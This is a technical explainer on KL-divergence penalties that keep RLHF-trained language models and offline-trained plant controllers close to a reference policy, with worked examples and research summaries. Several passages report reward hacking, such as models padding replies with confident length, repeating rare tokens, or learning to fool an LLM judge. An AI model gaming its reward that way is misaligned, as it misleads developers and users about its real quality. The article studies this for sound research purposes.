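# Keeping optimizers close to a reference policy in plant control and language models

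## What is a reference policy, and why stay close to one?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that it scores higher next time. Engineers often also choose a familiar way of behaving, called the reference policy, and subtract points whenever the system departs from it during training. Developers of chat models commonly use an earlier version of the same model as the reference. Engineers who train controllers for industrial plants can use a record of what human operators did.

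A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, after many rounds, settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". Unlike most policies, which spread probability over several actions, this one puts it all on a single action in each situation.

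In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that the reward function defines what the system should do and the learning algorithm determines how. An incomplete reward can therefore lead to bad behavior. The thermostat's reward leaves out fuel bills and wear on the heater, so a policy that flips the switch fifty times an hour can earn a perfect score. A proxy reward is a measurable score that a system trains on in place of what its designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the outcome the designers want gets worse.

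### Two running cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a chat model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. The model itself is the policy, since its situation is the prompt plus the text so far and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Because nobody has a formula for a good reply, the developers collect human judgments on pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model assigns to the chat model's replies. The reference policy is usually the chat model as it was before this reinforcement learning stage.

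The reward model's score is a proxy for how well the language model does in actual use. Lambert describes the two as at best correlated and lists ways the score can mislead. The model may write long, confident replies that score well without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. Here the model also earns higher scores on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of how well it does in use.

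The other case is a controller on a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. Once a minute, the controller reads the temperature and concentrations and sets a coolant valve or a cooling setpoint (a target that a simpler control loop then holds). An operator watches the same readings and may have to take over. The case is an illustration, but its parts are ordinary. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses temperature and concentration as the situation, coolant flow and valve position as the actions, and a cost for missing the target or using energy. Process engineers tend to minimize costs where other fields maximize rewards, but the two are mathematically the same with the sign flipped.

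Trial and error on a live reactor is rarely acceptable. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, point out that a badly chosen action can damage equipment or set off instability that spreads through the system. They also prefer not to train in a simulator, because accurate simulators are expensive to build, slow to run, and unavailable for most processes. That leaves offline reinforcement learning, which learns a controller only from records of past operation.

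The plant historian is the database that holds these records, which include measurements, setpoints and operator actions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *data historian* as a centralized database for statistical analysis of the process. MITRE's cybersecurity catalogue entry, *OT Process Data Historian*, adds events, alerts and alarms. Neither definition includes the operator's reasons, and no record can show what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

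The behavior policy is whatever produced the recorded actions. In a plant, as Durkin and colleagues note, it could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control, and nobody has written it down. The controller's reference policy is therefore a model of the behavior policy, fitted to data from the plant's historian.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how far a trained policy π has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a situation *s*, with the sum running over the possible actions *a*, it is

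$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a trained policy and its reference policy is the average, over the actions the trained policy takes, of the logarithm of the trained policy's probability for the action divided by the reference policy's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

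Suppose that in some situation, the reactor's operators left the coolant valve alone 80% of the time, opened it slightly 19% of the time and opened it fully 1% of the time. After training, the controller opens it fully 20% of the time in the same situation.

| Action | Operators (reference) | Controller (trained) | Log-ratio | Controller's probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave valve alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
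| Open slightly | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Open fully | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| **KL divergence** | | | | **0.44 nats** |

The full opening contributes more than the total divergence, because the controller chooses it twenty times as often as the operators did. In training, engineers multiply the divergence by a penalty coefficient, β, which is the amount of reward deducted per nat. At β = 0.5, the penalty in this situation is 0.22 units of reward, so the controller's new behavior is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than that.

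KL divergence is not symmetric. If we average over the operators' actions instead and invert the ratio, we get 0.80 × 0.29 − 0.19 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 3.00, or about 0.19 nats, which is less than half the earlier figure for the same two policies. The penalty in language-model training normally averages over the trained policy's actions, as in the table. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL and notes its main property, a large penalty wherever the new policy often does something the reference rarely does. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite.

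The usual penalty strongly discourages new actions but only weakly discourages dropping rare ones. Suppose a controller matches the operators except that it leaves the valve alone whenever they would open it fully. Its divergence from the operators' policy is 0.01 nats in the direction the penalty uses, but infinite in the opposite direction. This matters if the operators reserved the rare action for trouble that the instruments did not show.

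### Three reasons for staying close

People give different reasons for using the penalty. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two, preventing reward hacking and maintaining linguistic competence. A third reason, common where machines share a space with people, is that people can predict what a system will do if it behaves in familiar ways.

The worry about reward hacking is one case of a broader claim that estimates of reward or value are reliable only near the data they were learned from. A reward model is trained on judgments of replies of a certain kind. Its scores for very different replies are extrapolations, and an optimizer that only raises the score will tend to find replies that the model scores too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty in RLHF.

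Offline training of a plant controller has the same problem, but worse. Many algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. To update the estimate for one recorded minute, the algorithm adds that minute's reward to the highest estimated value among all the actions possible in the next minute. Some of those actions appear nowhere in the historian, so their values are guesses, and taking the highest value favors overestimates. The error then carries over into the estimate for the minute before. Durkin and colleagues describe the resulting policies as exploiting value that does not exist. (Bloor and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so their estimates for untried actions are too low.) A controller learning on the live plant would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but a controller trained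 offline cannot try it.

Pure imitation largely avoids the problem, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy which only copies the recorded behavior often cannot do better than that behavior. This is a drawback if the operators were not experts. The compromise is to optimize the policy while penalizing departure from the recorded behavior. Evidence for this reason to stay close would come from comparing estimated with actual results as the policy moves away from the data.

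Another reason to stay close is to preserve competence. A chat model enters the last stage of training with many abilities that the reward may never test, and training on a narrow score can damage them. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on a model that navigates city streets from written instructions. The researchers trained it with compass directions, then tested it with left and right. Its per-step accuracy on that test fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after fine-tuning on worked examples, but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in which forgetting of earlier tasks tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models with an R² of 0.96.

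That correlation supports the penalty less directly than it seems to. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, averaging over what the original model does. Lambert also reads this research as showing that reinforcement learning resists forgetting even without an explicit penalty, because the model trains on replies it was already fairly likely to give. The penalty may therefore do little to prevent forgetting. Rerunning the old tests on models trained with and without it would show how much it helps.

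A new controller for the reactor has no earlier skills to lose, so "existing competence" here means that of whoever ran the plant. Staying close to their behavior is supposed to pass that competence on to the controller, but it may not. Durkin and colleagues trained controllers on records from simulated feedback loops of a standard industrial type, using pure imitation and an offline learning method. Both approaches had trouble with lasting offsets from the target and with performance near the setpoint.

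The claim about anticipation depends on what people expect. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) distinguish three easily confused properties. Behavior is explicable if it matches what the observer expected, predictable if the observer can correctly say how it will continue after seeing the beginning, and legible if it reveals the system's objective. Suppose the controller opens the coolant valve slightly. The operator may find this normal, because it fits both a passing disturbance and the start of a change of product, but still be unable to predict the next ten minutes, which an operator who may have to take over needs to do. All three properties are defined by the observer's beliefs, which the KL formula does not include.

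The best evidence here comes from driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by having copies of one policy drive among each other, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Policies trained this way can reach their destinations using conventions that human drivers don't share. The researchers then added a KL penalty for diverging from a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, and tested the cars among replayed recordings of human traffic. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to about 0.7% of scenarios, but departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

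This experiment shows how far apart the three reasons are. The cars learned from 20 billion simulated steps, so their training did not depend on value estimates from a fixed set of records. They started from scratch, so there was no earlier competence to protect. Closeness to human driving still helped, apparently because it settled which of many workable conventions the cars would adopt. But the recorded drivers could not react, let alone predict anything, so the result is about fitting in with what people did. Whether a person in the next lane could have said what the car would do is a question for an experiment with people in it. (The penalty also ran in the opposite direction to the usual one, averaging over what the human model would do.)

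*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used a KL term for another purpose, to make game programs play more like people. It mentions that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had used one to help exploration and keep its strategies varied.

These three claims need different evidence: checks of estimates against outcomes, tests of old skills, and studies of what observers expect. Success on one is little evidence of success on the others. A perfect reward model would remove the worry about bad estimates, but an operator could still be just as puzzled by the system's behavior. A controller that reproduced a dangerous habit of the night shift might be entirely predictable to those workers and still be dangerous. In practice, a single penalty, the divergence multiplied by β, is often used to address all three concerns. This leaves open whether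 closeness to familiar behavior is a general means of safety or a training aid that sometimes helps safety.

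## How does the penalty work in training language models?

In RLHF, the penalty adjusts the reward model's score. A reply loses part of its score if it has become much more likely than it was under the reference model.

### One training step

The chat model samples a reply, one token at a time, and the reward model scores the whole reply. The program then runs the finished reply through the reference model, which writes nothing itself but supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole reply. The program does the same for the model in training and takes the difference, which is the log-ratio. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the reply, *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models that favor long answers, gives the corrected score as

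$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the log-ratio over many sampled replies is the KL divergence. The log-ratio of a single reply can be negative, which happens when training has made that reply less likely, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus. Because log-ratios are summed across tokens, many slight differences can add up to a large penalty on a long reply.

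The update at the end of the step makes replies with above-average corrected scores more likely and the others less likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average. The company DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 answers per question to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO usually subtracts the KL term from the training objective instead of from each reply's score, but the purpose is the same.

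Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 6. Partway through training, the probabilities have moved to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The third answer is now twenty times as likely as under the reference, so its log-ratio is ln 20, or about 3.0. At β = 1, its corrected score is 6 − 3 = 3, and the other two score 1.2 and 2.1. The average, weighted by the current probabilities, is 1.8, so the update makes the third answer more likely. At β = 4, its corrected score is 6 − 12 = −6, which is below the average, so the update makes it less likely.

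### Where training would end

Repeated over many steps, this procedure pushes the policy toward the highest value of average reward minus β times the divergence. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy has a closed form, which Lambert derives. Multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results sum to 1:

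$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see that nothing does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Put this into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. At π\*, every answer has the same corrected score, β ln *Z*, which leaves no score differences for the updates to act on.

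For the three answers, the formula gives these results:

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 4 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 70% | 63.2% | 23.5% |
| Second answer | 2 | 29% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Third answer | 6 | 1% | 3.2% | 49.9% |
| **Divergence from reference** | | 0 | 0.02 nats | 1.7 nats |
| **Average reward** | | 1.34 | 1.49 | 3.76 |
| **Average if the third answer is worth 0** | | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.77 |

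If the reward of 6 is a scoring error and the third answer is worthless, the last row of the table gives the true averages. At β = 4 the policy is very slightly better than the reference, because the gain from shifting probability from the first answer to the second outweighs the loss from making the third more likely. At β = 1 the policy is much worse than the reference, although the measured reward has nearly tripled.

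The strong penalty works in this case because the reference rarely gave the bad answer. If the reward model had mistakenly scored the second answer 6 and the third one 2, the second answer would have risen from 29% to 59% even at β = 4. The penalty offers little protection against scoring errors on answers that the reference already gives often.

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, uses the formula in reverse. A policy's log-ratios determine, up to a constant, the rewards for which it would be optimal, and the constant cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still uses β and the reference policy. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or a variant.

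### Bayesian updating or a makeshift?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the closed form has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) takes the place of the fit to the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

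Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several only if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarization and dialogue, where models trained only on reward became less fluent and more repetitive. Korbak and colleagues hold that a language model should represent a range of good texts, so an objective that always favors collapse is the wrong one. They also cite generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. From this they conclude that the penalty works because it fits the model to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

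The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target from reaching it. Developers who want a model that never swears could define the target by setting the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and keeping the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. If the trained model then behaves badly, they can ask whether the target was bad or the training failed to reach it.

Some alignment researchers object that staying close to the original distribution is a stopgap. They think a model should usually give whichever answer looks best, with no randomness. If a user wants ten different drafts, they argue, developers should reward variety directly, because there is no reason to think that web text has the right amount of it. They still see a more modest use for the penalty, which keeps the model exploring and keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can adapt.

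The disagreement depends partly on whether developers will ever have a reward they can fully trust. If they will, the sensible long-term plan is to improve the reward and drop the penalty. If people will never be able to score qualities like truthfulness reliably, staying close to existing text remains one of the few defenses against a faulty score. The disagreement also depends on what the model is for. Treating training as conditioning a prior on feedback is natural for a system meant to predict text or answer from existing knowledge, but less natural for one meant to choose actions.

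The algebra is correct on either view, so it doesn't settle the matter. Treating exp(*r*/β) as evidence is a modeling choice, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. Applying Bayes' rule also doesn't test whether the evidence is accurate. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the reference favors the second answer over the third by 29 to 1, but the four-point gap in reward multiplies the odds in favor of the third by *e*⁴, or about 55, whether or not its score of 6 is a mistake.

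### Early use and adaptive β

The penalty predates chat models and has roots in control theory. Korbak and colleagues trace its use in fine-tuning to Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) combined it with a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used this combination to train summarization models, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. Lambert notes that the InstructGPT team also mixed ordinary text prediction into the training to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. This suggests that the penalty alone had not preserved all of the model's earlier abilities.

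Choosing β in advance is awkward because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten moves the optimum exactly as far as dividing β by ten. One remedy is to choose a target divergence and let β adjust during training. *PowerGenie* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the design of power-converter circuits, uses the rule

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t \, e^{\alpha\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\mathrm{target}})}$$

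within fixed upper and lower limits. The constant α sets how fast β reacts. With α = 0.1, a policy that is one nat beyond its target raises β by about 11% at each adjustment, and β falls again once the policy is closer than the target.

An adaptive β works more like a limit on the total KL divergence than a fixed penalty per nat. If the reward model scored the third answer 60 instead of 6, a policy trained with a fixed β of 4 would give that answer almost every time. A controller with a target of 0.02 nats would keep raising β until the answer was rare again, unless β reached its upper limit first. The developers still have to choose the target, and a tight one can limit improvement. In the experiments in *ODIN*, a larger β limited the growth in reply length, a common symptom of reward hacking. But it also kept the policy near its starting point, and the replies did less well in comparisons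 with those of the original model.

### Why many reasoning models drop the penalty

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still penalize divergence from a reference policy. Developers are more divided over using the penalty for reasoning models, which work through mathematics or programming problems at length before answering. In much of the training for these models, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct replaces the reward model. According to Lambert, many developers removed the penalty as training runs grew longer and the reward became harder to exploit, and removing it left the model freer to explore. He cautions that developers may use techniques that their reports don't mention, so any count of training recipes is incomplete.

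*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that omitted the penalty. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty limited growth in answer length, which tends to accompany better results in reasoning models. The Skywork-OR1 team tested the penalty on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's divergence from the reference policy soon fell toward zero and its scores on a set of competition problems stopped improving, so the team trained without the penalty. The Light-R1 and Logic-RL teams kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

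The objection about exploration follows from the formula. If the reference does something once in a thousand tries, a model that does it routinely adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence each time. The penalty is the same whether the new behavior exploits the scorer or solves the problem better. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to 0 for this reason. It aims to teach a model when to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the original model rarely did.

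Other developers dropped the reference for a more practical reason. The reference is a second copy of the model, which takes up memory and has to process every reply. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because its two H100 processors could not fit both copies.

A weaker penalty is an intermediate option. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001. The smaller one gave better results and longer answers.

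Developers who keep the penalty mostly want stable training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. This is weak evidence for staying close to a fixed reference policy, because the paper's experiments trained policies from scratch. The penalty in those experiments measured distance from the policy that had just generated the data, so it limited the size of each update but not how far the policy could move overall.

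*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the penalty preserves competence. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did well without the penalty (β = 0), while one with 14 billion benefited from it. The paper suggests that the stronger model had more useful behavior to protect. But the larger model had also been through instruction training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of earlier training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) favors earlier training as the explanation, arguing that dropping the penalty mostly suits base models not fine-tuned on worked examples. Skywork-OR1 is a counterexample, since its 7-billion-parameter model had already learned from another reasoning model's answers.

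The kind of reward seems to matter at least as much. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using a rule-based check of the answers. The model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it, though they had not tuned β for this task. When another language model judged the answers instead, the penalty helped, because the model in training had learned to fool the judge. They also name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models trained without the penalty, and Kimi as one trained with it for stability.

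In addition to using the penalty, DeepSeek's developers limited their use of learned reward models, whose scores they distrusted. They used none for reasoning tasks, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. They did use a reward model for general helpfulness, which they had no rule to check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer risked reward hacking.

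### Resetting the reference

DeepSeek kept a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 but replaced the reference every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. *Scaling Up RL* also describes periodic resets, on the grounds that the KL term comes to dominate training and the updates shrink. The closed form predicts this slowdown. As the policy nears its optimum, the corrected scores of all answers become equal and the reward no longer changes the policy. A reset brings every log-ratio back to zero, so the reward can change the policy again.

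*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to control how fast the model changes. The training rewards shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Regularly resetting the reference lets the model keep shortening its answers in small steps.

Resets also change where training would end. Ackermann and colleagues show this by applying the closed form repeatedly. Suppose each period of training reaches its optimum and then supplies the reference for the next. After the first period, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β). The second period multiplies that by exp(*r*/β) again, and after *k* periods

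$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\left(e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^k = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/*k*. Four periods at β = 4 therefore produce the same policy as one run at β = 1. In the three-answer example, the probability of the third answer rises from 1% to 3%, 9%, 24% and 50%. No period moves the policy more than 0.16 nats from its current reference, yet the last policy is 1.7 nats from the original reference. Someone who monitored only the divergence from the current reference would see small values throughout, even as the mis-scored third answer grew to about half of the replies.

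In practice, training doesn't reach the optimum in each period between resets, and the path it takes can affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues got better true results from resets than from a weaker fixed penalty. Even so, a published β is hard to interpret without the reset schedule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400. If every period had reached its optimum, the model's β of 0.001 would have been equivalent to about 0.00004 with a fixed reference.

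## How are plant controllers kept close to operator data?

Offline training tends to overrate actions that nobody tried. Some remedies penalize the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and others lower the estimated value of actions that aren't in the records.

### How the error arises

Suppose a reactor is running slightly warm. The plant's operating records show that operators in this situation leave the coolant valve alone 80% of the time, open it slightly 20% of the time, and never open it fully. The true long-run values of these three actions are 5, 6 and 2. The last value is low because opening the valve fully would chill the reactor and stall the reaction. A neural network trained on the records estimates the first two values about right. But it extrapolates a value of 9 for opening the valve fully, because a little more cooling helped and the records contain no examples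 of much more cooling.

Training then carries the overestimate of 9 back to earlier situations. For a recorded minute that earned a reward of 1 and led into this situation, the algorithm adds the reward to the highest estimated value available next, discounted by 1% for the delay, and gets 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. With the correct value of 6, it would get 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. The earlier situation now looks better than it is, so the controller learns to steer toward it and then open the valve fully.

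The highest estimate can be too high even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten untried valve settings are equally good, and each estimate is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. The algorithm uses the highest estimate, which has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being too high. Small errors also accumulate. If taking the highest estimate adds 0.1 at every update and the discount factor is 0.99, the excess eventually builds up to 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01, or 9.9. Online learning has standard ways to stabilize value estimates, such as training two value networks, but Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) write in *HOFLON* that these only slightly reduce the overestimation and don't remove its cause.

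Offline training can still improve on the recorded operation without trying anything new. If one shift heats the reactor quickly and another settles it smoothly, a controller can learn to do both. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes this as reconnecting fragments of recorded operation, and adds that a controller cannot learn operations missing from the data.

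### BRAC: a divergence penalty

Behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC), which Wu, Tucker and Nachum introduced in 2019, uses much the same penalty as RLHF. An actor-critic method trains a policy together with a value function that scores the policy's actions. Engineers train the policy to maximize its estimated value minus β times its divergence from π_b, the fitted model of the behavior policy:

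$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of records and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the estimated value of an action. The divergence *D* can be the KL divergence or another measure. With KL, the best policy for fixed value estimates has the closed form from language-model training, with the estimated value in place of the reward. A fitted model usually gives an unrecorded action a small probability instead of zero. If it gives the full opening 0.1%, the results are:

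| | Leave alone | Open slightly | Open fully | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 6 | 2 | |
| Estimated value | 5 | 6 | 9 | |
| Model of the operators | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| Controller, β = 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 5.3 |
| Controller, β = 0.5 | 15% | 28% | 57% | 3.6 |
| Controller, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |

The controller is slightly better than the operators when the penalty β is 1, but much worse when β is 0.5. No one could detect this difference from the records.

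One of BRAC's two versions applies the penalty only when updating the policy. The other, BRAC-v, also subtracts the penalty from its value estimates, so it assigns a lower value to situations that the policy could exploit only by departing from the operators' behavior. In the example, this lowers the earlier minute's estimated value from 9.9 to 6.3, slightly below the correct 6.9.

The method's results depend heavily on the records. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares BRAC-v with pure imitation on simulated running, hopping and walking robots. With records from a single half-trained controller, BRAC-v did better on all three tasks. With records from a controller whose behavior kept changing as it learned, BRAC-v did better at running but scored only 10 at hopping and 36 at walking, while imitation scored 364 and 519. Plant records that span several shifts and retunings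 are probably more like the second kind.

### TD3+BC: squared distance from the recorded action

TD3+BC, published by Fujimoto and Gu in 2021, needs no model of the operators. It combines TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as valve positions, with behavior cloning, which is another name for imitation. For each recorded situation *s* and action *a*, it compares the policy's action π(*s*) directly with *a*. Training minimizes the loss

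$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) + \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q|}$$

The first term favors actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalizes the squared distance from what the operators did. Dividing α by the average size of the value estimates keeps the balance between the two terms the same if engineers rescale the reward, whereas with a fixed β in RLHF the balance would change. A larger α lets the controller move further from the data, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger β.

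Suppose the recorded valve openings in some situation average 30%, and the estimated value rises linearly by 8 as the valve goes from closed to fully open. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an opening of 0.30 + 4λ. If the value estimates average 100 in absolute value, λ is α/100, so α = 2.5 gives an opening of 40% and α = 10 gives 70%.

A squared-distance penalty is equivalent to a KL penalty if both policies are bell curves of the same fixed width. When operators disagree, it can pull the controller toward a setting that none of them used. If the day shift kept the valve at 10% and the night shift at 50%, for example, the penalty pulls the controller toward 30%.

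### CQL: pessimism about value

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, changes the value function instead of restricting the policy. To the usual training loss it adds a term that, in each recorded situation, equals a chosen weight times

$$\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \sum_a \hat p(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

where *p̂* is how often the records show each action. Minimizing this term lowers every action's estimate in proportion to its share of the sum of *e*^*Q*, and raises it in proportion to its recorded frequency. In the reactor example, the full opening has 94% of that sum and a recorded frequency of zero, so its estimate falls quickly. The other two actions have 2% and 5% of the sum but 80% and 20% of the records, so their estimates rise at first. The usual loss keeps those two close to the observed results. It does nothing to hold up the estimate for the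 full opening, because nobody recorded one.

The policy then favors the action with the highest estimated value. CQL therefore discourages unfamiliar actions without using a reference policy, and its training objective neither measures nor penalizes how far the controller moves from the operators' habits. Those habits still affect the controller through how often each action appears in the data.

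Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a 2021 method that several plant studies use for comparison, evaluates only recorded actions. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turned out in each situation, then imitates the records, giving exponentially more weight to actions that did better than expected. Other methods set hard limits on the actions a controller may consider.

### DeepThermal: advice to operators at coal plants

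DeepThermal recommends control settings to operators at four coal-fired power plants in China to help them burn coal more efficiently. Control at such plants depends heavily on the operators' experience, so the system learns largely from human decisions. Zhan and colleagues used one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. They condensed these into 30 to 50 actions at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. They left out older records because equipment changes and wears.

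The DeepThermal team thought methods that keep a policy close to the recorded behavior were too conservative to improve much on mediocre operation, so DeepThermal has no penalty for diverging from the operators' policy. The team trained a simulator on the records and then trained the controller in it, with two safeguards against the simulator's errors.

One safeguard adds small random disturbances to the inputs of each simulated step and discards the step if the predictions vary too much. The other estimates how densely the records cover the combination of plant condition and action. If the density *p* falls below a threshold *l*, training uses a reduced reward:

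$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l - p)}$$

The constant κ sets the size of the reduction. At κ = 5, which the team used in its robot benchmarks, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. A density above the threshold leaves the reward unchanged, even if the operators rarely chose that action.

This also differs from a KL penalty when the plant enters a rare condition. The density can then be low even if the controller does exactly what operators did there, so DeepThermal would reduce the reward, whereas a KL penalty would be zero. DeepThermal also separately estimates safety problems, such as violations of pressure and temperature limits, and training gives these more weight whenever their expected total exceeds a set limit.

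In six tests at two of the plants, operators followed the recommendations for about one to two hours. The peak gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points across the tests. In the test with the largest gain, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. These gains would matter commercially, since the paper estimates that half a point at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each figure is the peak from a short before-and-after test, with no parallel period of ordinary operation. The tests can't separate the effect of the recommendations from other changes in the plant or from operators paying closer attention.

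The team wanted the simulator to take the controller beyond what they call the operators' "stereotyped" strategies. They did not state predictability to operators as an aim or measure it. But the display shows each recommended value below the current one and marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. Operators can therefore see and reject a proposed change even if they did not expect it.

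### Cooling a data center

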